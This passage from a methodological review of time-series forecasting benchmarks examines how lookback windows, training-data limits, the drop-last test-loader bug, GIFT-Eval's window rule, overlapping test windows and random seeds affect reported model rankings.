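In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) measured which lookback windows work best for different models. They built channel-independent and channel-dependent versions of four models: PatchTST, TimeMixer, TSMixer (which alternates small networks over time and over variables) and Crossformer (a transformer that attends first over time and then over variables). They added a channel-independent DLinear and a channel-dependent iTransformer, making ten variants.

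They tested these on the four ETT datasets, Weather, Electricity and Traffic, at the usual four horizons. For every combination of model, dataset and horizon, an automatic search tried 20 settings, varying the lookback window L over 96, 192, 336, 512 and 720 together with the learning rate, dropout, network size and depth. The search selected the setting with the lowest validation MSE. They averaged test errors over five seeds and didn't discard any test windows.

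Channel-independent models mostly did best with 336 or 720 steps, and 96 steps was best in only 11% of cases. For channel-dependent models, 96 or 192 steps was best in 55% of cases. This fits the theory of Shi and colleagues, but only as a tendency, since a longer window was best in the other 45%. The sampling rate also mattered. Models tended to do best with about 96 steps on the hourly ETT sets and more than 336 on the 15-minute sets, and both lengths correspond to roughly four days.

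At H = 720, more models of both kinds did better with longer windows. Shi and colleagues held the horizon fixed and left its effect on the best L open, although the formula for d* might suggest that longer horizons favor shorter windows, because B increases with the horizon.

One pair of models shows how the choice can reverse a ranking. On Weather at H = 96, the channel-dependent Crossformer beats the channel-dependent TimeMixer when both receive 96 steps, and loses to it when both receive 336. With tuned windows, the average ranks over the seven datasets were as follows (1 is best, 10 is worst):

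| Model | Channel-independent | Channel-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 2.14 | 5.43 |
| TSMixer | 2.71 | 5.00 |
| TimeMixer | 5.29 | 6.57 |
| DLinear | 5.43 | not tested |
| iTransformer | not tested | 5.86 |
| Crossformer | 7.29 | 8.14 |

Across the four models with two versions, the channel-independent version won 21 of 28 comparisons. Abdelmalak and colleagues attribute this to the datasets and support their explanation with a Granger test. The test measures how much a linear forecast of one variable from its own past improves when the past of a second variable is added. Its F-statistic is near 1 when there is no improvement beyond chance. On the standard datasets, F averaged 2.46 with 30 past steps and 1.23 with 192, so other variables add little once a model has a long history of the one it is forecasting.

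The result reversed on six simulated chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, whose variables drive each other by construction. The channel-dependent version won 18 of 24 comparisons, and DLinear came last on five of the six systems. The preference for channel-independent models with long windows may therefore not carry over to data with stronger links between variables.

The ranks may be unreliable because Abdelmalak and colleagues copied some scores from an earlier paper instead of tuning those models, including all of PatchTST's scores on Electricity and Traffic. The copied Traffic scores of PatchTST and the channel-dependent TimeMixer are identical at all four horizons, which looks like a transcription error. PatchTST came first on three datasets, including Electricity and Traffic. When the ten variants are ranked on only the other five datasets, the channel-independent PatchTST and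 TSMixer tie with an average rank of 2.6.

Some averages also do not match the detailed results. iTransformer ranks first on ETTh2 with a listed average MSE of 0.363, but its scores at the four horizons (0.324, 0.396, 0.447 and 0.441) average 0.402, which is worse than PatchTST's 0.365.

The search also ran only twenty trials across five window lengths, or about four per length, while several other settings varied at the same time. A length may have scored best because it happened to be paired with a good learning rate. DLinear's error on Weather is higher at H = 96 than at H = 192 (0.374 against 0.210), which suggests that at least one search failed. The figures on preferred lengths draw on many separate searches, so they are more reliable than the exact ranking of the models.

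### How far the window moves a single model's score

A cleaner way to see the effect of L is to follow one model while only the window changes. Ait Yahia and colleagues did this for the linear version of CycleNet, using the test logs in its public repository, which cover five seeds. They also collected published scores for SparseTSF. That model sorts the window by position in the cycle, so that all the 3 p.m. values form one short series, and applies the same small linear map to each. These are the MSEs averaged over the four horizons:

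| Model | Dataset | L = 96 | L = 192 | L = 336 | L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleNet | ETTh1 | 0.433 | – | 0.416 | 0.430 |
| CycleNet | ETTm1 | 0.386 | – | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| CycleNet | Weather | 0.255 | – | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| CycleNet | Electricity | 0.170 | – | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| CycleNet | Traffic | 0.486 | – | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| SparseTSF | ETTh1 | 0.428 | 0.413 | 0.404 | 0.394 |
| SparseTSF | Electricity | 0.222 | 0.183 | 0.171 | 0.163 |
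| SparseTSF | Traffic | 0.635 | 0.467 | 0.429 | 0.405 |

The SparseTSF scores come from an older test loader with drop-last switched on, so their levels can't be compared with CycleNet's, but the change along each row is informative. On Traffic, SparseTSF's error falls by 0.230 between L = 96 and L = 720. Nearly three quarters of that drop occurs between 96 and 192 steps, where the window first covers a full week. CycleNet's error on the same data falls by 0.080, from 0.486 to 0.406. CycleNet uses the time index to align its learned cycle with the window, so it has information about the position in the cycle even when the window is short.

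On ETTh1, CycleNet does best at L = 336 and loses most of its improvement at L = 720, while SparseTSF keeps improving up to 720. The number of weights may explain the difference. At H = 96, lengthening the window from 96 to 720 steps raises CycleNet's parameter count from 9,480 to 69,384, but SparseTSF's only from 41 to 145. A model that adds so few weights is less able to fit noise, which is consistent with the role of N in the theory.

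How large are these changes beside the differences that papers report between models? Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce a comparison, by the developers of a model called PhaseFormer, in which six models all received 720 steps. The six were PhaseFormer, PatchTST, iTransformer, SparseTSF and two other very small models, TimeBase and FITS. The next table sets the gaps in that comparison beside the change in CycleNet's error between its worst and best L:

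| Dataset | Effect of L on CycleNet | Gap between first and second model at L = 720 | Gap between first and last of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| ETTm1 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Weather | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| Electricity | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Traffic | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.032 |

On all five datasets, changing CycleNet's lookback window changes its score by more than the gap between the top two models. On ETTm1, Electricity and Traffic, the change is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six models. When a table compares models that use different windows, the differences in their scores may therefore be mostly due to the windows.

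### Matched or tuned lookback

Researchers can set the lookback length L in two ways. With a matched lookback, every model receives the same L. With a tuned lookback, each model receives the L that gives it the lowest validation error. These conventions measure different things, so model rankings can differ between them even when the experiments are run correctly.

A matched lookback gives every model the same information. If two networks see the same 336 steps and one forecasts better, the difference must come from the network or its training. Matching therefore suits tests of whether adding a single component improves a model. It also suits applications with little history. For example, a grid operator with four days of readings from a new customer has no use for a model's score at L = 720. Matching also takes less compute, because it requires no search over L.

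However, models with the same lookback window do not always use the same information. CycleNet and TQNet use each window's position in the cycle as well as its values, so at L = 96 they can distinguish a Thursday from a Friday even when DLinear cannot. Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend that papers state whether a model uses such information.

Any common value of L also favors some models over others, which is a more serious problem. L = 96 handicaps models that need a long history, many of which are channel-independent. Models such as CycleNet are handicapped by a long window, and CycleNet does almost as badly on ETTh1 with 720 steps as with 96. A common L, like a common horizon, also covers different lengths of time in different datasets. For example, 336 steps cover two weeks in Traffic but only 56 hours in Weather.

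The argument for tuning the lookback window is practical. Sun and colleagues note that a forecaster normally has all past data available and can use as much of it as helps. No user would limit a linear model to four days of traffic data because a competing transformer works best with four days. If the aim is to find out which model forecasts a dataset best, each model should be tested with its best window.

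The main drawback of a complete search is the computation it requires. A search like that of Abdelmalak and colleagues, with ten variants, seven datasets, four horizons and 20 trials, takes 5,600 training runs before any repeats with different seeds. Long windows also need more memory. Several variants in that search, including the channel-dependent PatchTST, ran out of memory on the Traffic dataset.

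Tuning also makes a result harder to interpret, because a model may win through better design or only because its search happened to find a better window. The choice of candidate lengths matters too. CycleNet's error on Traffic is still falling at L = 720, so a search that stops there may understate its accuracy. Sun and colleagues searched further, using lengths that fit each dataset's cycle, such as 168, 336, 672 and 1,344 steps on the hourly datasets. Each of these covers at least a full week, unlike a 96-step window.

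The two conventions are compatible, and a few papers report both. In *PHAT*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare a new transformer with 18 other models on 14 real datasets. For the main results, they tune L for every model, choosing from 96, 336 and 512 steps on the larger datasets and from 36 and 104 on the small ones. An appendix adds comparisons at a fixed L. The headline result, first place for PHAT on 71 of 96 scores, comes from the tuned comparison. In describing the setup, they say only that they "report the best performance" over these lengths, so it is unclear whether they chose L by validation or test error.

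Sun and colleagues also combine the two views. Alongside their tuned results, they plot the errors of their own network and of DUET, a larger attention-based model, at each window length on Electricity and ETTm1. Their network can do worse than DUET with short windows but overtakes it with longer ones. Such a plot shows that the ranking depends on L, which a single matched or tuned result would not reveal.

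Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend reporting every model at a common L, such as 720, and at its best L among 96, 336 and 720. This takes fewer training runs than two separate experiments, because a researcher who trains every model at all three lengths can compare them at any one length and also at the length with the lowest validation error for each model. If the same model wins both comparisons, its lead doesn't depend on which one is used. If it wins only at L = 96, the results support only the narrower claim that it does well with little history.

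### When the choice of window favours one side

Limiting linear baselines to L = 96 is probably the easiest way to make a new model look good. SparseTSF, whose forecast is a linear map of the window, has an average MSE of 0.635 on Traffic with 96 steps and 0.405 with 720. A new model that scored 0.450 under the same test procedure would have 29% lower error than SparseTSF with 96 steps, but 11% higher error than SparseTSF with 720. Comparing models that all have L = 96 is valid, but it does not show that linear models forecast poorly in general.

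A comparison is lopsided when only the new model gets a longer window. *Efficiently Enhancing Long-term Series Forecasting via Ultra-long Lookback Windows*, by Tong and Yuan, presents IRPA, an add-on of four linear layers that condenses a very long history. IRPA receives 480, 1,920 or 3,600 steps, depending on the dataset's sampling rate, while every baseline receives 96. Tong and Yuan report that adding IRPA lowers the MSE of iTransformer by 9.7%, TimesNet (a convolutional model) by 14.4%, PatchTST by 15.0% and DLinear by 25.2%.

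These figures combine the effect of the add-on with that of up to 37 times as much history. Lengthening the window can lower error without any change to the model. CycleNet's error is between 4% and 16% lower at its best window than at L = 96, depending on the dataset. Abdelmalak and colleagues cite IRPA as a case where combining the two effects may overstate the gains.

To justify their design, Tong and Yuan plot the baselines' errors for windows of up to 3,600 steps on Weather at H = 720, and report that existing models overfit or run out of memory as the window grows. This supports the claim that IRPA can use histories that other models cannot. To measure IRPA's benefit over a well-configured baseline, they would have needed to give each baseline its own best window on every dataset, which for many would probably be between 96 and 720 steps.

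A researcher who tunes L for every model can still bias the result by choosing L on test error. The reported score is then the lowest of several noisy test errors, so it tends to be too low. If five window lengths had the same true error, and their test errors varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.004, the lowest would on average be about 0.005 below the true error. Real test errors at different L are correlated because they come from the same test period, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still matters when leading models differ by 0.001.

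Sun and colleagues measured the effect by analysing their experiment both ways. They compared their simple feedforward network, SFNN, with DUET and iTransformer on seven datasets at four horizons, with ten runs each. They first chose L for each model on test error, which they describe as common practice, and then on validation error:

| Result over 28 combinations of dataset and horizon | SFNN | DUET | iTransformer |
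|---|---|---|---|
| First places, L chosen on test error | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| First places, L chosen on validation error | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| Average error relative to SFNN, L chosen on test error | 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.101 |
| Average error relative to SFNN, L chosen on validation error | 1.000 | 1.028 | 1.117 |

Choosing the lookback window L by test error made SFNN's competitors look stronger than they were. The largest change was on ETTh1 at H = 720, where choosing L by validation error instead raised iTransformer's MSE from 0.516 to 0.733 and DUET's from 0.450 to 0.523, while SFNN's stayed at 0.436. On Traffic at H = 192, the same change moved iTransformer from first place to last. A model whose error varies strongly with L benefits most from choosing L on test data, because its lowest error is far below its typical error.

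Choosing the lookback window by validation error instead of test error raises the reported error of every model, including the winner. On a solar power dataset at H = 96, SFNN's MSE rose from 0.154 to 0.176, which put it behind DUET. The higher figure is the fairer estimate because users have to choose a window before they can see the data they are forecasting.

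## Limiting the training data and the test windows

The split and the lookback window determine how many windows a dataset yields, but researchers often use only some of them, partly to save computing time. On Traffic, with L = 336 and H = 96, a channel-independent model has 11,849 training windows for each of 862 sensors. That makes 10.2 million examples per epoch, and a hyperparameter search runs many epochs.

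Memory can be a tighter limit, especially for channel-dependent models. The transformer in *XCTFormer* (Zexer and Azencot, 2026) relates every patch of every variable to every other patch, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of patches. With 12 patches per sensor, the Traffic dataset would produce 10,344 patches and 107 million pairs. A tenth of the sensors would produce about 1 million pairs. The model has an optional component that compresses the attention, but using fewer channels is a simpler way to save memory.

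In few-shot experiments, researchers deliberately train on a small part of a dataset to show that a model can learn from few examples. The amount of training data can matter more than the size of the model. In *QUITOBENCH*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Crossformer (1 million parameters) and TimesFM (200 million) on different amounts of traffic data from the payment platform Alipay. For both, more training data lowered the error substantially more than extra parameters did. Since the best lookback window also gets shorter when data are scarce, limiting the training data can change which model ranks first.

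### What "10 percent of the data" can mean

The training period of ETTh1 has 8,640 hours, which yield 8,209 windows at L = 336 and H = 96. A researcher could reasonably describe any of these selections as 10 percent of the data:

| What the researcher keeps | Training windows | Hours they touch | Stretch of calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the windows | 821 | about 8,620 | 360 days |
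| Every tenth window | 821 | 8,632 | 360 days |
| The first tenth of the windows | 821 | 1,252 | 52 days |
| The first tenth of the period | 433 | 864 | 36 days |

Training on a random tenth of the windows cuts the computation per pass to a tenth but leaves out almost none of the year's measurements. Away from the two ends of the period, every hour belongs to 432 windows, of which about 43 remain in the sample. The chance of missing such an hour is 0.9^432, which is practically zero. In practice, only hours close to the ends drop out, about 18 of them on average.

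Training on only the first tenth of the period is a much stricter limit. Its 433 windows all come from 36 days (864 hours) in the summer of 2016, while the test period begins in late October 2017. Because neighbouring windows overlap heavily, Shi and colleagues estimate that the number of independent examples is roughly proportional to the number of windows divided by the length of the lookback window. Only two windows fit into the 36 days without overlapping, compared with 20 in the full training period.

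When the limit is a share of the training period, how strict it is also depends on L and H. The first 5% of the period is 432 hours, which is exactly one window at L = 336 and H = 96. With the same L and H = 720, a window takes 1,056 hours, so even the first 10%, or 864 hours, is too short for one. A few-shot table that covers all four horizons must therefore use a shorter lookback window, a larger share or a different rule at H = 720.

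Data outside the limit can still influence the model. A model trained on 864 hours with early stopping on the full validation period also depends on another 2,880 hours, more than three times the training data. If the code computes the mean and standard deviation for scaling from all 8,640 hours, the inputs also carry information about the hours excluded from training. A paper that claims few-shot learning should state whether the limit covers early stopping and scaling.

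### How published experiments limit training

Shi and colleagues use "the first p percent" of the training set, at several sizes, to measure how error falls with the amount of data D. They find that the curve A + B/D^α fits well. With p = 10, their wording could mean either the first tenth of the windows or the first tenth of the period, and on ETTh1 one reading gives almost twice as many windows as the other.

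Keeping the beginning of the training period also affects how recent the data is. On ETTh1, the first 10% ends 444 days before the test period starts, while the full training period ends 120 days before it. A model trained on a larger share therefore gets newer data as well as more of it, and the fitted curve combines both effects.

To check whether the position of the data matters, Shi and colleagues trained NLinear on four different slices of Weather, each with 10% of the training data. They used L = 336 and H = 192 and ran each slice three times:

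| Start of the slice within the training period | MSE in the three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.223, 0.221, 0.221 | 0.222 |
| 40% | 0.220, 0.221, 0.221 | 0.221 |
| 60% | 0.222, 0.223, 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 80% | 0.223, 0.224, 0.221 | 0.223 |

A tenth of the Weather training period is about 26 days, so these slices come from different seasons. The averages still lie between 0.221 and 0.223, and the later slices do no better than the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position of the slice matters less than the randomness of training. They normalise each window separately, which removes much of the difference between a cold month and a warm one.

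The result supports their use of the first p percent for drawing a curve, but gives less support for using it to rank models. All three runs on the slice starting at 40% scored better than all three on the slice starting at 60%, so the 0.002 difference is probably real, and it is as large as MARO's lead over SRSNet on Weather at H = 96. The experiment used only one linear model on one dataset, and it did not test a slice from the very beginning, which the first p percent always includes.

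Another way to limit the training data is to keep only the newest part. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) trains its transformers on the most recent 365 days before each split date. After each forecast, the split date and the training window both move forward by one horizon. This resembles practice in an electricity company, where the latest year of data is usually available and the most relevant. A year also covers every season, which the first 10% of a dataset often does not.

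Ait Yahia and colleagues thinned their training windows to save computation when fitting linear maps. They used every second window on the hourly datasets, every fourth on the 10- and 15-minute datasets, and every window on Exchange. With L = 720 and H = 96, this halves the 7,825 training windows of ETTh1 but still covers the whole year. This is unlikely to change the result much, because each discarded window starts one step before or after a retained one.

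### Drop-last and the missing test windows

Code can also leave out test windows by accident. To save time, a benchmark scores its test windows in batches, and the number of windows is rarely a multiple of the batch size. The Informer code turned on drop-last for testing, which skips the last batch if it is incomplete, and many later projects inherited the setting. The repository for FITS, a small model that forecasts from low frequencies, describes the problem, as does *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a forecasting benchmark with 25 multivariate datasets.

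The option did address a real problem. As Zexer and Azencot explain, code that computes an average error for each batch and then averages those numbers gives too much weight to a small final batch. On ETTh1 at H = 720 there are 2,161 test windows. A batch size of 16 gives 135 full batches and one leftover window, which would count 16 times as much as any other. Discarding the last batch prevents this distortion, but it also removes test data. The remedy is to weight each batch b by the number of windows n_b that it contains:

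$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\text{MSE}_b}{\sum_b n_b}$$

This gives the same result as averaging over all windows, whatever the batch size. Some of the older code also stacked the predictions in an array that required batches of equal size, so switching drop-last off caused an error until the developers changed how the code joined the batches.

Drop-last removes the windows left over after the test set is divided into full batches. With a batch size of 32, 2,161 windows fill 67 batches and 17 windows are dropped. With a batch size of 128, they fill 16 batches and 113 windows are dropped, or 5.2% of the test windows. Test loaders keep the windows in chronological order, so the dropped ones are always the latest. At a batch size of 128, the code never scores the last 113 hours of the test period.

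Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on ETTh2 by switching drop-last on and changing the batch size. They illustrate the problem with H = 336, for which the test period yields 2,545 windows. The next table combines the resulting losses with their measured errors:

| Batch size | Windows lost at H = 336 | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
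| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

Between the smallest and largest batch size, the error falls by 17% for PatchTST, 13% for DLinear and 9% for FEDformer, an older transformer that works with frequencies. FEDformer is the best of the three when the code scores every window, but PatchTST is better at batch sizes of 64 and above.

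The size of the effect suggests that the end of this test period is unusually hard to forecast. If all the scores are for H = 336 and each network stayed the same while only the test batches changed, the 113 windows dropped at a batch size of 128 had an average MSE of about 1.40 for PatchTST, 1.21 for DLinear and 0.84 for FEDformer. PatchTST's average on the remaining windows was 0.375. PatchTST gains most from drop-last because it has the highest error on the discarded windows.

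Qiu and colleagues consider discarding the last batch inappropriate unless all methods use the same strategy. Their own results show that a common strategy is not enough, because the best model at a batch size of 512 is not the best on the full test, even though all three models in each row of the table lose the same windows. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, noticed that different batch sizes gave their methods test sets of different lengths, and made the lengths equal. This removes one source of unfairness, but the results are comparable with other papers only if every window is scored.

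The effect is largest on small datasets. *SparseTSF* (2024) reports that drop-last markedly improved scores on ETTh1 and ETTh2 at large batch sizes and had relatively little effect elsewhere. Its appendix repeats the main comparison with the corrected code, and the SparseTSF model remains competitive. Ait Yahia and colleagues advise that when a paper reports both original and corrected results, readers should use the corrected ones for comparisons with other papers.

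More recent papers often state how they handle the last batch. *Aurora* (2025) and *LightGTS* (2025), which present pretrained forecasting models, both switch drop-last off for all baselines. However, the problem persists in public code. In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test loaders of 16 model repositories. Five (FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch) still discarded the last test batch by default. The repository of RLinear, a linear model, does the same, but it was last updated before anyone had reported the bug. S-Mamba also has the option on but tests with a batch size of 1, so it loses no windows.

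Amplifier and TimeKAN are baselines in current papers, so anyone who reruns their code unchanged may reintroduce the error into a new table. xPatch keeps the option on to match published baselines and links to separate results without it. Its default scores are therefore comparable with those in older papers but not with corrected ones.

### Why GIFT-Eval uses so few windows

Some benchmarks limit the test windows by design. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) is a benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, with 23 datasets and about 144,000 series in its train and test portion. It evaluates models on consecutive test windows whose forecast targets do not overlap. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) writes out the rule for their number W, where n_min is the length of the shortest series in the dataset:

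$$W(H) = \min\!\left(20,\ \max\!\left(1,\ \left\lceil \frac{0.1\,n_{\min}}{H}\right\rceil\right)\right)$$

The test therefore covers about the last tenth of the shortest series, with at least one window and at most 20. The windows fill the last W × H steps of each series. Because n_min applies to the whole dataset, one short series limits the number of windows for all the others. If the shortest series has 500 steps and H = 48, every series gets two windows, even one with 10,000 steps.

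The hourly series that GIFT-Eval calls ETT1 has 17,420 steps and 7 variables, like ETTh1. For the short horizon, H = 48, a tenth of the series divided by H is 36.3, which rounds up to 37. This exceeds the limit of 20 windows, so the test uses 20 and covers 960 hours, or 40 days. For the long horizon, H = 720, the same division gives 2.4, which rounds up to three windows and covers 2,160 hours, or 90 days. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists the same window counts for these two horizons, and four windows for H = 480.

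These windows lie in the last 3,020 hours of the file, which the conventional split of ETTh1 leaves unused, so the two benchmarks test models on separate parts of the same series. A pretrained model's score on this GIFT-Eval task is not comparable with a score from the usual ETTh1 tables, even if both use the same error measure and horizon.

The test period also changes with the horizon. A model may do worse at H = 720 than at H = 48 because the longer horizon is harder, or because the additional 50 days are harder to forecast. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* separates these effects with a second set of tests, which uses the H = 720 starting points for every horizon and scores the first 48, 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps after each. On ETT1, this gives three starting points, so the test at H = 48 covers only 144 hours.

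Using few test windows limits computation when a benchmark contains many series. On Loop Seattle, a traffic dataset with 323 series, the 15 windows at H = 720 still require 4,845 forecasts. Some researchers reduce computation further by leaving out whole datasets. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which adapts a pretrained tabular model to forecasting, uses all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks for its main results. Its ablation studies, which change one component at a time, omit the largest datasets because of their resource requirements, so its evidence about individual components comes only from the smaller datasets.

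GIFT-Eval's targets do not overlap, but its inputs do, and the target of one window becomes part of the history of the next. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting with additional context, takes windows from GIFT-Eval and, after keeping one, skips enough of the following ones that neither histories nor targets overlap. It also limits medium-horizon configurations to about 600 windows and long-horizon ones to about 300, so that a few large sources do not dominate. It samples windows from the capped sources with a fixed, published seed (42), which helps others recreate the selection.

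GIFT-Eval-CTX also selects windows by difficulty. It forecasts each candidate window with several of the best models on GIFT-Eval and keeps the window only if every model has a relative absolute error of at least 0.10. This leaves more room to measure improvement, but average errors on the remaining windows overstate these models' errors on ordinary data.

### Dense scoring and what overlapping windows add

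QuitoBench, by Xue and colleagues, limits the number of test series rather than the number of windows. It sorts Alipay's series into eight groups by trend strength, seasonality strength and predictability, then draws up to about 162 from each group. This produces 1,290 test series, and each group has a similar influence on the average. Under the same classification, half of the series in GIFT-Eval fall into one group, with weak trend, weak seasonality and low predictability.

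For each selected series, QuitoBench moves the test window forward one step at a time, as the standard benchmarks do. This produces about 16 million predictions per model, which Xue and colleagues say is 10 to 100 times as many as sparse schemes produce. They argue that the larger number makes each series' error estimate much more stable.

They describe the number of windows inconsistently. They give the formula T − H + 1 for a test period of T steps, and a maximum of 1,489 windows at H = 48. But the test periods they list have 552 steps for hourly series and 3,312 for 10-minute series, which would yield 505 and 3,265 windows.

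On hourly data, dense scoring has the advantage of averaging over all starting hours, because it moves the window one step at a time. GIFT-Eval's horizons of 48, 480 and 720 steps are all multiples of 24, so every forecast for a given series starts at the same hour of the day. A model that is unusually good at forecasting from that hour could look better than it would in general use.

However, most of the additional windows are not new evidence. Two windows that start k steps apart share H − k of their H target steps. If the correlation between their errors equals that share, 1 − k/H, then N overlapping windows provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

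$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{H}\right)} = \frac{N}{H}$$

For an hourly QuitoBench series at H = 48, the 505 dense windows provide about as much evidence as 11 independent ones. The same 552 hours can hold 11 non-overlapping windows, so dense scoring makes about 46 times as many forecasts for roughly the same evidence. On the 10-minute series, 3,265 dense windows provide about as much evidence as 68 independent ones. A limit of 20 non-overlapping windows would discard much of that evidence, but 69 would preserve nearly all of it.

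The same calculation applies to the standard benchmarks. The 2,161 test windows of ETTh1 at H = 720 are equivalent to about three independent windows, the number GIFT-Eval uses for this horizon. Treating them as 2,161 independent observations in a significance test would make the standard error about 27 times too small.

QuitoBench's longest horizon, H = 512, is an even clearer case. An hourly series yields 41 windows, which together cover a single 23-day period, and any two of them share at least 472 target hours. Averaging over 1,290 series helps more than adding overlapping windows, but the series are not fully independent either. They all come from one company's platform and cover the same 23 days in July and August 2023, so a single event on the platform could affect many of them.

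## Repeating runs with different random seeds

Training the same network twice with the same split, lookback window and test windows can give different errors, because the initial weights and the order of the training windows are random. Many researchers therefore train each model with several seeds, often three to ten, and report the average error. The variation between these runs indicates whether a gap between two models could be due to chance in training.

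### What a seed controls

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that turns one internal state into the next. The seed sets the first state, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In a forecasting experiment, these numbers determine the initial weights, the order of the training windows and, in networks with dropout, which units the code switches off at each update.

Some models also use random numbers when they forecast. Chronos draws each future value from a probability distribution, so the same history can produce different forecasts. The test itself can also involve randomness. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) corrupt the input history with simulated faults, such as drift or missing readings, and draw each fault's severity at random. In such a test, every model should receive the same corrupted inputs.

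A seed reproduces the same random choices only within one version of one program. Python, NumPy and PyTorch each have their own generator, and a script that seeds only one of them leaves the others unseeded. If a researcher adds a layer to a network, the code draws extra random numbers for that layer's weights, which usually changes all later draws, including those that set the order of the training windows.

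Readers also cannot tell from the number of seeds which steps the researchers repeated. Brigato and colleagues set each network's hyperparameters with a single search, then trained the final network with three seeds, so their runs do not capture any variation from the search.

### The same seeds on another computer

Two computers can produce different results from the same seed because they round numbers at different points. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. It gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library. The differences are tiny at first, but training can amplify them over thousands of updates. PyTorch has a setting that forces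 a fixed order of operations, which usually slows training. It helps repeated runs on one machine match, but does not guarantee the same result on another GPU or with another software version.

In *MarathonTS*, Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) measured how much results change when the hardware and software change but the seeds do not. Their benchmark compares methods for generating long artificial series, including pretrained forecasting models that continue a real series. They ran it on an NVIDIA L4 GPU and on an NVIDIA H200, with the same settings and the same ten seeds. The table lists the differences. The percentages for Chronos and the retrained generators are median changes in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the distribution of generated values is from that of the real ones.

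| What they ran on both GPUs | Difference between the runs |
|---|---|
| TimesFM and Timestral, pretrained models used without random sampling | Practically none |
| Chronos, a pretrained model that samples its forecasts | 48% |
| Diffusion-TS, a generator trained on each dataset | 13% |
| Methods built on a variational autoencoder, also trained on each dataset | 9 to 28% |
| Prediction models trained on identical series | At most 0.04 in MASE |

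Chronos was not trained here, so its results differed only because it drew different samples. A rounding difference can change one sampled value, which Chronos then uses as input for the next. GPUs can also generate different random numbers from the same seed, so switching to the second GPU acted much like changing the seed. The trained generators differed because early stopping selected different epochs, up to 148 apart for the autoencoder. These percentages describe the quality of generated series and do not translate into changes in forecast error.

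The rankings also changed: the 13 methods included in both runs had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.64, which means that about 14 of the 78 pairs of methods swapped places. Much of this instability comes from the trained generators. In these runs, Varshavskiy and colleagues trained each generator only once per dataset and used the ten seeds to draw different samples from it, so the variation across seeds does not include the effect of retraining. The effect of the hardware also cannot be separated from that of the software, because the records list only the required software versions, and the versions actually used on the L4 are uncertain.

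The ETT values also differed between the two runs, although the series had the same length, dates and split. Varshavskiy and colleagues could not establish why. The file now available from the source matches the one used in the L4 run, so the copy used in the main run, on the H200, is the unusual one. The difference changed the metrics for the real series by at most 0.0003. The other eight datasets were identical in both runs.

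They could detect this because they had compared the values themselves. Their code also stores a hash of every prepared series, a short string computed from the contents that changes if any value changes, and warns users whose copy does not match. This is an easy safeguard for any benchmark to add, and it is useful because sources change. The Bitcoin file in MarathonTS, for example, gets a new upload every day.

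### What the plus-or-minus sign means

Papers often give a score such as 0.348 ± 0.005 without explaining the second number. It may be the standard deviation s of the runs, which describes how much single runs differ. It may be the standard error of their mean, s/√n for n runs, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which is the standard error times a factor t that depends on n. For runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, these are:

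| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0050 | 0.0029 | 0.0124 |
| 5 | 0.0050 | 0.0022 | 0.0062 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.0016 | 0.0036 |

Three runs with a standard deviation of 0.005 could be reported as ±0.003 (the standard error) or ±0.012 (the 95% confidence interval). A standard deviation estimated from so few runs is also uncertain. If errors are normally distributed across runs, the 95% interval for the true value extends from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. By default, `numpy.std` divides by n instead of n − 1, which makes the result 18% smaller for three runs.

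### How much scores vary between seeds

*Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* includes a table of four models under different seeds, with ± values for the MSE between 0.003 and 0.009. The paper doesn't define the sign, but its checklist mentions three repeats. If the values are standard deviations over three runs, a t-statistic can test whether the gap d between two models exceeds the seed noise:

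$$t = \frac{d}{\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/n}}$$

On all seven datasets, the two best of the four models are TimeFT, which the paper introduces, and TimeMosaic:

| Dataset | TimeFT | TimeMosaic | Gap | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.348 ± 0.005 | 0.360 ± 0.004 | 0.012 | 3.2 |
| ETTm2 | 0.255 ± 0.003 | 0.256 ± 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
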